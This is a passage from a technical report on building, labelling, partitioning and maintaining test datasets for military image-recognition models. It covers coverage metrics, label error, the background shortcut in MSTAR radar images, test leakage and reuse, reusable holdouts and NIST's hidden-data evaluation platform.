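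Evidence on how many factors a failure usually involves comes mainly from conventional software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. Testing every pair of values could expose it. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) found that roughly 40 percent of the failures in a web server depended on a single value and another 30 percent on a pair of values. Pairwise tests would not have been guaranteed to find the remaining 30 percent. NIST has not seen a software failure that needed more than six factors.

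Trained models may not follow the same pattern, but combinations of conditions matter for them too. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) cites an accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A test set with white trucks on dark roads and dark trucks against bright skies would miss this problem because it would include both conditions but never together.

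A team can instead cover every triple, which takes at least 27 cases because any three factors have 27 combinations of levels. It can also strengthen the design only where it expects problems. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, points out that what a design guarantees depends on how testers divide conditions into factors. If the team merged light and air into one nine-level factor, covering every pair would also cover every triple of light, air and one other factor. That design also needs at least 27 cases.

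Software testers can often run each case once, but testing a trained model requires many images per case because similar images can give different results. Each row of the table is therefore a category of images, and the sample-size calculation applies to each row separately.

### Measuring the coverage of existing data

Teams can also use this approach to find gaps in data they already have. They tag each image with its levels and calculate:

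coverage = combinations present in the dataset / all possible combinations

The twelve cases cover all 135 pairs (a coverage of 1) and 240 of the 540 triples (0.44). Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), from Virginia Tech and NIST, adapted this measure to compare two datasets by calculating the share of combinations in one that are absent from the other. If the pictures from a planned mission contain 100 pairs and 15 of those pairs never appear in the training data, the result is 0.15.

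One of their tests used aerial images of California. A model trained to recognise aircraft in images from the south of the state did worse in the north, while one trained on northern images did equally well in the south. The northern images covered 10 percent more of the southern pairs than vice versa. Lanus and Freeman also describe later work in which researchers retrained a model with a few images from the new area. Choosing images that filled gaps in coverage gave better accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

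*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on handwritten digits. The researchers trained a model on upright digits, rotated the test digits, and separated images with only familiar pairs of features from those with at least one unfamiliar pair. At a rotation of 30 degrees, the model got 76 percent of the familiar group right and 51 percent of the unfamiliar group. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49 and 18 percent.

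When the researchers described each image by only three factors (its digit, whether the digit had a closed loop, and how much ink it contained), coverage did not correlate with error. The correlation appeared after they added a factor that changed with rotation, which they obtained from a second neural network. A military team that leaves out an important factor could likewise measure excellent coverage and still have a poor test set.

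Researchers have disagreed about how useful coverage is. Critics argued that it did not predict errors on natural images, and Cody and colleagues presented their results on digits as a counterexample. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) accepts that coverage is useful but notes that how useful depends heavily on the dataset. On this evidence, coverage works well for finding missing conditions but is a poor basis for certifying that a test set is adequate. *M³-Test* instead judges a set of tests mainly by the failures it exposes.

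### Collecting rare, scarce and sensitive data

A team can use recordings from ordinary flights or stage scenes by parking vehicles and flying over them. Ordinary recordings show conditions in roughly their natural proportions, at least for the places and seasons of the flights. Staging lets the team fill every row of its table, but in artificial proportions.

The Department of Defense guidebook treats statistical representativeness as a requirement for valid data, but also suggests that testers may need to prioritize edge cases and conditions that were sparse in the training data. A dataset of limited size cannot fully satisfy both aims.

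Suppose one vehicle in 500 on a mission is an ambulance. A representative set of 2,000 vehicles would contain about four, too few to estimate how often the model mistakes ambulances for armoured carriers. The team therefore adds 300 staged ambulance sightings. If the model misidentifies 30 of those and 100 of 2,000 other vehicles, the raw error rate is 130/2,300, or 5.7 percent. Weighting the results by how often each kind of vehicle occurs gives 5.0 percent, which is a better estimate of average performance but does not show the 10 percent error rate on ambulances. The team should report both figures and record the weights.

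Oversampling is harder to correct in training data. The guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that have none because its training images contained too many giraffes. A vendor that trains a model heavily on tanks so that it misses none may cause it to report tanks that aren't there.

Enemy equipment is hard to obtain for testing. An army with two captured tanks of one type can photograph each of them a thousand times, but the photographs will still show only two sets of paint, damage and stowed kit. If both tanks appear in both the training and test data, the model could score well by recognising the individual vehicles. Keeping one tank entirely for testing is better, although a single tank is weak evidence about the rest of the type. Mock-ups and artificial images can supply some of the missing variety.

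Secrecy limits who can use the data and who can check it. The Virginia Tech team first ran its exclusion experiment on restricted radar images for Project Maven. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, the team had to repeat the experiment on open data before it could publish. Outside researchers can look for mistakes in RarePlanes but not in the radar set. A classified test set may contain the most realistic images but have the fewest people available to find its errors.

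Drone footage shows people, homes and number plates. The guidebook includes disguising personal information among the cleaning steps, but this can distort a test. If a team blurs number plates on civilian cars and leaves military markings sharp, a model may learn to classify vehicles with a blurred patch as civilian. Applying the same blur to randomly chosen parts of both kinds of vehicle would make the blur a much weaker clue.

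### Labelling and label error

A label is the correct answer that testers use to grade the model's output. Labelling military images takes analysts who can tell an armoured carrier from a self-propelled gun in a few dozen pixels and who have permission to see the images. These analysts are likely to be in demand for other work. Lanus and Freeman note that labelled data are often difficult to get because of the cost. They add that where an AI model is needed, there is often no existing system that can produce the labels.

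Staged scenes are easier to label because the team knows what it parked and where. This is especially useful for camouflage, because someone labelling only from the image will miss some well-hidden vehicles, making the labels worst in the cases that matter most. With a log of vehicle positions, the labeller can mark even a barely visible vehicle. The team then needs a rule for vehicles that are completely hidden, since no model could find them from the image alone.

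Teams check labels by having two people label the same images independently. Suppose each analyst examines 1,000 patches of ground and marks 60 as containing a vehicle, and 45 of those patches are the same. They agree on 970 patches, or 97 percent, mainly because most of the ground is empty. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

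Two people who each marked 6 percent of patches at random would agree on 0.06² + 0.94², or about 88.7 percent, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.970 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Although the analysts agree on 97 percent of patches, each left unmarked about a quarter of the vehicles the other marked.

Intersection over union is the usual measure of how closely two boxes around a vehicle match. It is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 20 by 10 pixels, one shifted 5 pixels lengthways, have a value of 150/250, or 0.6. The same shift with boxes of 10 by 5 pixels gives 25/75, or 0.33. Many tests count a detection as correct if the value is above 0.5, so a small disagreement that doesn't affect the result for a nearby vehicle can cause a correct detection of a distant one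 to be counted as an error.

When two analysts label an image differently, a third can settle the disagreement. The team should still keep the original answers, because the level of disagreement shows how hard the images are to interpret and how far to trust the labels. High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct, because two analysts can make the same mistake.

Label errors limit how high a score can meaningfully go. If 3 percent of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model will score 97 percent, and a model that scores 99 percent must be reproducing some of the mistakes. Errors concentrated on hard images can also rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose an area has 60 vehicles and the labellers overlook six under nets. A model that finds all 60 gets six false alarms and a precision of 0.90, while one that overlooks the same six gets a perfect score.

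In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used public test sets, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. On the mislabelled images, smaller models often did better than larger models once the labels were corrected, even when the larger models had scored higher on the original labels.

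In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, contained an error. MMLU is public, and thousands of researchers could examine it. Military test sets have far fewer users to notice mistakes, so a buyer should have a random sample relabelled and publish the estimated error rate with the scores. If two vendors' scores differ by less than that rate, they may be too close to rank.

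### Cleaning and partitioning

Cleaning involves correcting or removing faulty records. The Department of Defense guidebook also lists fixing labels and removing outliers from numerical data. It then describes transforming data into useful categories, converting them to consistent units and filling in missing values.

Removing outliers can help training but spoil a test. An image half full of dust is an outlier in most collections, but it may show the conditions the buyer wants to test. A team should remove images when the recording is corrupt or shows something outside the intended use, and keep them when they are merely difficult. It should make these decisions before seeing any model's results, because it might otherwise discard the images on which a favoured product failed.

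When developers partition the data, they commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent for testing. The guidebook allows this portion to be split further into one test set for the developers and one or more independent sets for outside testers. It recommends that testers take part in the partitioning and check that each portion is large and varied enough.

The usual random split does not work for video. A ten-minute flight filmed at 30 frames a second produces 18,000 frames. If a developer assigns 20 percent of them to the test set at random, about 96 percent of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training and validation data, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The developer would then be testing the model on near-copies of the frames used to build it. Every frame from one flight must therefore go to the same side of the split.

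Putting separate flights in the training and test sets may not be enough. If two flights pass over the same tank on the same gravel an hour apart, the model can still rely on the gravel. Teams that want to know how a model will perform in a new place should hold back whole sites for testing, and individual vehicles where possible. The same rule applies when developers rotate data between training and validation.

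Grouping leaves fewer units to divide. A collection of 40 flights has only 40 units, so a 20 percent test set would contain eight flights, perhaps none of them in rain. The team may have to assign flights deliberately so that the test set covers the conditions it needs, then record how it assigned them.

According to the guidebook, test data can be too similar to the training data or too different from it. If the two are very similar, the result reveals little about how the model performs in unfamiliar conditions. The model may also fail on very different data without testers learning why. A practical solution is to use one test set that resembles the training conditions and another that differs from them in known ways. If the model performs worse on the second set, testers can look for the cause among the factors that changed.

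### Data cards and accreditation

A data card is a short record that accompanies a dataset. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that it include the data's source and a contact, why and when the data were collected, a description of the items and labels with examples, every transformation or artificial addition, and any known limitations or risks. For the vehicle finder, a useful card would also give the number of separate flights and vehicles, the agreement between labellers, and the weights for rare events.

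These details can change how a buyer interprets a score. If the card shows that a set's 20,000 images came from six flights in one week of June, the set might be less varied than its size suggests. Lanus and Freeman observed in 2025 that good practices for documenting data, models and evaluations were still not commonly used.

The Pentagon also requires three formal checks: verification, validation and accreditation. DoD Instruction 5000.61, its policy on modelling and simulation, applies them to models and their associated data. According to the guidebook, that data includes the data used to train and test AI.

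| Check | Main questions | A problem it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are the data correct, properly labelled and formatted, sufficient in quantity and variety, and free from tampering and unwanted bias? | Labellers marked some carriers as tanks |
| Validation | Do the data cover the mission and represent its conditions? Do the labels include everything that matters? Has the team dealt with secrecy and privacy? | All the images show snow, but the mission is in a desert |
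| Accreditation | For which tests and missions are the data acceptable? | A buyer wants to reuse drone images to test a satellite system |

A dataset can pass verification but fail validation. For example, five thousand perfectly labelled pictures of vehicles in snow are correct data, but they are nearly useless for a desert mission. Accreditation is an official decision that a dataset is acceptable for a stated use, so a dataset accredited for comparing vehicle finders at 500 to 2,000 metres is not automatically acceptable at 5,000 metres. The guidebook suggests asking whether performance declines gradually or suddenly at the edge of the accredited conditions.

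Verification is easier to make objective than validation. Testers can count missing fields, relabel a sample and plot the data to look for odd values. For validation, the guidebook states that measures of how well a dataset matches the expected operating environment are generally lacking, and that expert judgement will probably have to suffice until later tests provide results. Coverage figures can inform that judgement, but experts still have to choose the factors.

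Instruction 5000.61 leaves the details of accreditation to the military services and other parts of the Pentagon. According to the guidebook, the test community is expected to insist on accrediting any data set aside for independent tests. The guidebook also states that, as of February 2025, there was no official guidance on how to meet the instruction's data requirements. Later editions are meant to cover the subject more fully as the Pentagon and the services develop their policies. A test team should therefore look for newer rules from its own service before it starts collecting data. If it finds none, it will need to agree on written criteria with the accrediting official in advance, since the official could otherwise reject the finished dataset for reasons nobody had mentioned.

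### A dataset for the vehicle finder

Suppose the army stages each of the twelve cases 32 times, on different days and with different vehicles when available, for a total of 384 encounters. If recall is about 90 percent and the encounters are independent, the overall margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Each level, such as night, appears in four cases, or 128 encounters, which gives a margin of about 5 points. The margin for a single case is about 10 points, so a poor result in one case is a reason to collect more data there.

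These margins count each encounter once, however many frames the drone records, and the team must still reweight the results for a particular mission.

The team adds 32 encounters with netted vehicles on clear nights, because the table leaves out that combination and an enemy might use it often. It also stages 300 encounters with ambulances. If a model never mistakes one for an armoured carrier, the team can be 95 percent confident that the rate of that error is below about 1 in 100. To measure false alarms, the team flies over similar ground that has no military vehicles.

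The army gives vendors a separate development set from other sites, with examples of every level but not every combination of levels. It withholds all the flights from the test sites. Position logs show which vehicles are present, two analysts independently draw boxes around them, and a third settles disagreements. The data card records all this and also notes, for example, that every carrier in the set came from the same two battalions.

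This plan is still expensive because it needs more than 700 staged encounters, not counting the empty ground. A smaller army might begin with eight encounters per case, or 96 in all. The overall margin of error would double to about 6 points, which is precise enough to reject a bad product but probably not to choose between two good ones. The army could then spend the rest of its budget on the conditions where the leading products differ.

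## How shared test sets wear out and are kept valid

A shared test set is usually most useful when it is new, because vendors have not yet adapted their products to it and its images show current equipment in the conditions the buyer cares about. Both advantages fade over the years. High scores can also hide a flaw the set had from the start, as happened with MSTAR, a public collection of 1990s radar images of military vehicles.

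### MSTAR and its near-perfect scores

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency produced MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) using synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. An aircraft sends out pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into an image as if one very long antenna had received them. Masarik (2022) gives the pixel spacing as about one foot, so a tank is about 25 pixels long.

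Most researchers use MSTAR's public set of ten vehicle types, including two tanks, several armoured carriers, a self-propelled howitzer, a lorry and a bulldozer. The collectors imaged each type from almost every compass direction, with one vehicle at the centre of each image. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that MSTAR includes three grassland sites but most of the public images come from one.

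The standard split separates training and test images by depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down at the vehicle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes training models on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and testing them on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Early classifiers used hand-designed features, such as the pattern of strong reflections from a vehicle. Deep networks, which learn their own features, later raised accuracy to about 99 percent.

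At that level the test can barely distinguish good models from one another. A network with 99.1 percent accuracy makes 29 mistakes, and the margin of error is about a third of a percentage point, or 11 images. The split is also easy, because two degrees is a small change of view and most test images closely resemble training images of the same type of vehicle, seen from the same direction and probably on the same field.

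### Recognising the background

Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting clutter, the radar term for echoes from the background, as Shaya (2026) recounts in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* The methods could do this because the training and test images shared the same clutter. The imagined model in an earlier example similarly recognised tanks by the gravel under them.

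Shaya repeated the demonstration with a modern network. The images were 128 pixels square, and Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero in both the training and the test images. This removed the vehicle and left a frame of background 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a second version, Shaya blacked out everything except a 64-pixel square around the vehicle, and accuracy was 98.5 percent.

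So the vehicle is enough for a high score, but a model can achieve most of that score without it. The experiment does not show how much an ordinary network, trained on whole images, relies on the background. To measure that, researchers have to test a network that is already trained. Shaya cites one such study from 2021, in which Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the test images only. Accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as far as when they hid the vehicle (27 percent). Part of that fall may have come from the blank areas, since the network had not been trained on images with parts missing.

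A third method divides the credit between parts of the image using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Suppose a network's confidence in the right answer is 0.10 for a blank image, 0.30 for the background alone, 0.80 for the vehicle alone and 0.95 for both. Adding the background raises confidence by 0.20 if the image is blank and by 0.15 if it already contains the vehicle, so the background's Shapley value is the average, 0.175. The vehicle's is 0.675, so the background gets about 21 percent of the credit.

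*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that background clutter accounted for more than 20 percent of the influence on classification in every standard network it examined on MSTAR, and that in two of them clutter had more influence than the vehicle. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) reports a clutter share of 55.71 percent for one network. The first paper's training method reduced the share to below 10 percent in every network but slightly lowered accuracy on the standard test. A contest scored on MSTAR accuracy would therefore have favoured the networks that relied more on clutter.

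Nobody has fully explained why a model can identify the vehicle from the grass around it. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point to similarities between the training and test sets in clutter texture and in the ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness. Shaya adds that the collection details that might settle the matter are not public. A good data card would have included each vehicle's location.

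### Scores on harder collections

Later collections are larger and more varied. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency helped build xView, a set of satellite images covering more than 1,400 square kilometres, with about a million labelled objects in 60 classes. In *xView*, Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) tested a standard detector on it and got a mean average precision between 0.15 and 0.26, depending on how they prepared the images. This measure averages precision over many levels of recall, then over all classes, and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored below 0.01 on pickup trucks despite more than a thousand examples.

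Those numbers are not comparable with MSTAR's 99 percent, because the xView detector had to find objects in a large scene as well as name them. Label errors may also explain some of the shortfall. Lam and colleagues accepted a batch of labels if it reached 0.95 recall and 0.75 precision against boxes drawn by experts, so up to a quarter of the boxes in an accepted batch could have matched no expert box.

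ATRNet-STAR is a closer successor to MSTAR. A team at China's National University of Defense Technology released it in 2025. It contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil scenes. Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers, first on a random split and then on splits in which the test images differed from the training images in one known way. ConvNeXt, the second network in the table, is a widely used image classifier.

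| Difference between training and test images | Best of ten classifiers | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Depression angle | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Compass direction | 29.0% | 21.1% |
| Scene | 33.6% | 16.5% |

The random split probably inflates the scores of all ten classifiers. The radar recorded each view in four polarisations, so a random split can put one version of a view in the training set and another in the test set. This overlap may also help explain the mild drop for polarisation.

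For the change of scene, the classifiers were trained on the sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on the city, factory and woodland scenes. This left fewer images for training, but the new scenes were the main problem. A ConvNeXt that Shaya trained on the same simple scenes scored 96.8 percent on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8 percent on images from the new ones.

Shaya also ran the masking experiment on this collection.

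| Input to the network | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Using five kinds of scene did not stop networks from relying on the background as a shortcut. On the random split, a network given only the background was right 63.3 percent of the time. In new scenes, accuracy rose by 8 points when Shaya hid the background. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background more than ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs, although the two scored almost the same on whole images under the random split.

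The change of scene also changed the ranking of the ten models. ConvNeXt fell from second place to seventh. The model that ranked first in new scenes, which was designed to separate the vehicle from the clutter, had ranked only fifth on the random split. An army that relied on random-split scores would therefore not have chosen the best of the ten for use in a city.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when test items get into the training data, where a model can memorise the answers. If a model's true accuracy is 80 percent and it has memorised a tenth of the test set, it will score 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100 = 82 percent, which could be enough to win a close contest.

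Test images can end up in training data by accident. The MSTAR test images have been available to download for decades, and a vendor that gathers every radar image it can find may collect them without noticing. Near-copies, such as neighbouring frames of drone video, are harder to spot. Shaya chose not to split images at random because views of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost identical.

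A buyer who has access to a vendor's training data can search it for copies and near-copies of the test images. Otherwise, the buyer can compare the model's score on the old test with its score on new images of the same kind. A much lower score on the new images suggests that test images leaked into the training data, although the new images may also be harder.

### Overfitting through reuse

A test set can mislead even when every vendor has kept it out of the training data. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 90 percent, and testers score them all on the same 400 images. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the top scorer will get about 94 percent, roughly 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. On new images, it should average 90 percent.

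The 100 models could come from 100 vendors, or from one vendor that tried 100 settings and kept the best. With ten models, the winner would score about 92 percent. A larger test set also shrinks the effect, and with 1,600 images the best of 100 models would score about 92 percent. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, so their errors are less independent and luck adds less to the winning score.

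Developers who learn from each score can distort results more than luck can. If each image needs only a yes or no answer, a developer can learn an image's label by changing that one answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the total rises or falls by one. About 400 submissions would reveal every label in the test set.

How much reuse matters in practice was an open question until 2019, when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, re-created the ImageNet test set. Researchers had been tuning models on the original for almost a decade. The team drew 10,000 new images from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers the same instructions. They then divided any fall in accuracy into three parts:

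fall = effect of reuse + difference in difficulty + sampling error

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop, which left test set reuse and a difference in difficulty as possible explanations.

To test whether reuse or harder images explained the drop in accuracy, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test. If reuse were to blame, they should have lost more, because their developers had had longer to adapt to the old test. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking largely held. The top model on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, was 64th on both. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and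 that reuse had done little harm.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained most of the extra difficulty. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets by selection frequency, the share of labellers who agreed that an image showed its stated object. With few labellers per image, that share is a noisy estimate, and selecting by it lets in some images that are harder than the estimate suggests. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy unexplained.

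This is reassuring for ImageNet, but less so for a military test set. The original ImageNet test had 50,000 images, so if 100 models all had a true accuracy of 80 percent, the luckiest would score less than half a point too high by chance. On a set of 400 encounters, it would score about five points too high. The ImageNet ranking also stayed stable on new images of the same kind as the old ones, whereas ATRNet-STAR's ranking changed a great deal when the scene changed.

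### Ageing

A test set becomes outdated when conditions in the field change. For example, crews may weld cages over their turrets to stop drones, a new type of carrier may enter service, or the buyer may switch to a sharper camera. Suppose 30 percent of enemy tanks now have cages, and a model's recall is 0.50 on those tanks and 0.90 on the rest. Its recall in the field is 0.78, but it still scores 0.90 on the old test, which has no caged tanks.

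Unlike the other two problems, ageing affects a test set just as quickly when developers have never had access to it. MSTAR has one radar band and a resolution of 0.3 metres, while the newer ATRNet-STAR has two bands and resolves details half that size. Images of civilian objects also become dated. Recht and colleagues used photographs from the same period as the original dataset because cars and mobile phones had changed so much.

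Changes in how a force uses its sensors can reduce a test set's validity as much as new equipment can. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR at some depression angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. If drones have to fly higher to avoid new air defences, and so look down more steeply, a test set from the old flights may be of very little use for predicting accuracy on the new ones.

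Updating the training images for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the rest. In another of Shaya's experiments, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the new angle and ten did not. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those ten was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at the new angle. The network classified 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 updated types, perhaps because it had learned to associate the new angle with those types. Its accuracy on the updated types was 68.6 percent. An army that updated its training and test images for the same 30 types would get a decent score and not see the errors on the other ten.

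### Keeping the test data hidden

The most direct defence against leakage is a sequestered test set, which an independent party holds and developers never see. xView partly follows this approach, since its creators withheld some of the images to score a public competition. The principle is old in radar recognition. Ross and Mossing (1999) listed a better understanding of independence in evaluation among the lessons of the MSTAR programme.

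The independent party should run the models on its own computers, because a vendor that is sent unlabelled images could have analysts label them by hand. Running the models costs money, requires staff who can get unfamiliar software to work, and means that vendors must hand over a valuable product. Engineers are trying to remove that last obstacle with double-blind tests, in which the developer never sees the data and the evaluator never sees the model's parameters. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments, and NIST is working towards a similar aim with OpenMined, a developer of privacy software.

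Hiding the test data doesn't stop overfitting if vendors can submit repeatedly and see their scores. It also doesn't fix flaws in how the images were collected. If the Air Force had hidden the MSTAR test images in 1995, a network that recognised patches of grass would still have scored well, because the test images showed the same grass as the training images.

### Limiting what each score reveals

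An organiser can cap the number of submissions. On a 400-image test set, reducing submissions from 100 to ten lowers the amount that luck adds to the winning score from about 4 percentage points to about 2. However, a cap gives developers less help in finding faults, and a firm may try to get round it by entering through subsidiaries. Rounding scores to the nearest whole percent also helps, because changing a single answer then rarely changes the reported score.

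Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the best-known reusable-holdout method in 2015. The organiser gives developers one dataset and hides another, and a program scores each submission on both.

1. If the two scores are close, say within 3 points, the program reports the open score. The developer could have worked that out already and learns almost nothing about the hidden set.
2. If they are further apart, the model has probably overfitted the open set. The program reports the hidden score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
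3. When the budget runs out, the organiser retires the hidden set.

The program also adds noise to the 3-point threshold so developers can't find its exact value. For a model that scores 93 percent on the open set and 91 on the hidden set, the program would return 93. For one that scores 97 and 90, it would return something like 90.4. A large hidden set can stay valid through a very large number of submissions, as long as few of them overfit.

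The method makes scores less precise. The first developer in this example got a figure 2 points too high, and a buyer may have to choose between products that differ by less than that. On 400 images, the margin of error on one score is already about 3 points, so the threshold would have to be wider still. The method suits sets with many thousands of independent items, which few armies have. The ladder, a simpler scheme from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. For a small military set, the safest course is probably to let vendors practise on a development set, and then to score each final product only once on the hidden set.

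### Refreshing, versioning and retiring

Only new data can fix an ageing test set. An organiser might replace a quarter of the items every year, which also limits the damage from any leak. The main obstacle is cost. Liu and colleagues report that eight people spent six months collecting the images for ATRNet-STAR, and that 14 labellers and two inspectors then worked for about four months. That is about 112 person-months if everyone worked full time, and the dataset still included no enemy vehicles. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* suggests that the expense of flying a radar is probably why nobody had replaced MSTAR after more than 20 years. SAMPLE pairs real images with simulated ones as a cheaper alternative.

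Scores on new items also can't be compared directly with old scores. The team that rebuilt the ImageNet test set copied the original procedure as closely as they could and still produced a noticeably harder test. A model that scores 86 percent on this year's version of a test may well be better than one that scored 90 percent on last year's.

Version control at least makes the problem visible. Each release of the data needs a number, a list of changes and a digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed, and papers need to report that number with each score. These details are easy to get wrong. Shaya points out that ATRNet-STAR's advertised total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Liu and colleagues count more than 50 experimental configurations in which researchers have used MSTAR, so readers can't tell from "99 percent on MSTAR"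 which test was run.

To allow comparison across versions, the organiser keeps a stable core of items, perhaps 100 out of 400, in every release and reports the score on them separately. If model A scored 88 percent on the core and model B scores 93, B is probably better, despite its lower total. But with 100 items, the margin of error on a score near 90 percent is about 6 points, so the core needs to be fairly large to separate models with close scores. If the organiser still has the old model, running it on the new version gives a better comparison.

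The fixed core of a test set wears out first, because every vendor is tested on it every year. Organisers can watch for this by comparing gains on the core with gains on the refreshed items. Suppose an old model scores 90 percent on the core and 84 percent on the refreshed items, while a new one scores 95 and 84 percent. The new model has improved only on the older items, which suggests that they have leaked.

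At some point the organiser should stop using a set. Sensible triggers, written down in advance, include:

- the leading scores lie within the margin of error of each other, or within the estimated rate of wrong labels;
- someone finds test items in a vendor's training data;
- a fresh sample from the field gives a clearly different result;
- the force changes its sensor, or the enemy its equipment.

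MSTAR has met the first of these for years. Yet more than half of the studies on recognising targets in radar images still used it, according to Liu and colleagues in 2025, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still describes it as a challenging benchmark. Retiring a test set is unpopular because a new one has no past results to compare with. There is also no agreed timetable for retesting, so the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon study how often it should re-evaluate deployed systems.

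### NIST's hidden-data platform

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that applies several of these remedies. NIST (2026) describes it as a neutral third party between organisations that supply unpublished data and developers that submit models. NIST runs the tests itself and plans a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, dataset, metric, score and uncertainty.

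NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, each with a version number. One has 641 trials on reading measurements from quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices, and another has 10,000 on checking genetic variants. The third, which is the nearest to a military task, has 3,000 trials on spotting public-safety emergencies in video. A model must answer whether three frames show an emergency, and its score is a weighted sum of its miss and false-alarm rates. If 100 models all had a true accuracy of 90 percent, luck would raise the highest measured accuracy by about 1.4 points on 3,000 trials, compared with nearly 4 points on 400.

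The platform is still small. It opened with results from a single example model, and testing of outside models was due to begin in August. NIST's *FAQs* caution that results on so few datasets should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. NIST treats submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material, and intends to add enough security to handle operational data in that category. A defence laboratory could then use the platform to test vehicle-detection models on restricted drone images, but classified images would need a separate system.

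### Openness and secrecy

Keeping a military test set secret prevents gaming and also denies adversaries useful information. A published set would show them which vehicles the army can recognise and under what conditions, and its gaps would be just as informative. If the set included no vehicles under camouflage nets on clear nights, an adversary would have good reason to move netted vehicles then.

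Outsiders were able to find MSTAR's flaw because they had the images, as did the people who found thousands of wrong labels in ImageNet. The owners of a secret test set have little reason to look for mistakes in their own work. If MSTAR had been secret, the Air Force might have gone on buying classifiers that scored well on it by recognising grass instead of vehicles.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the army is buying a system, because a leaked test can't be repaired before the contract is signed. Secrecy limits outside scrutiny, but the army can recover much of it. It can publish its collection method and a development set made the same way at other sites, so that outsiders can look for flaws the hidden set may share. It can also let a few cleared researchers from outside the programme examine the current hidden set, and release each set after retiring it if the contents are no longer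 sensitive.

The owners can also run the known checks themselves. Shaya recommends reporting background-only and vehicle-only accuracy beside every headline score, which requires two extra training runs. To check a finished vehicle detector without retraining it, testers can replace the vehicles in some of the hidden images with nearby ground and count how often the model still reports a tank.

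## Software testbeds for running repeatable tests

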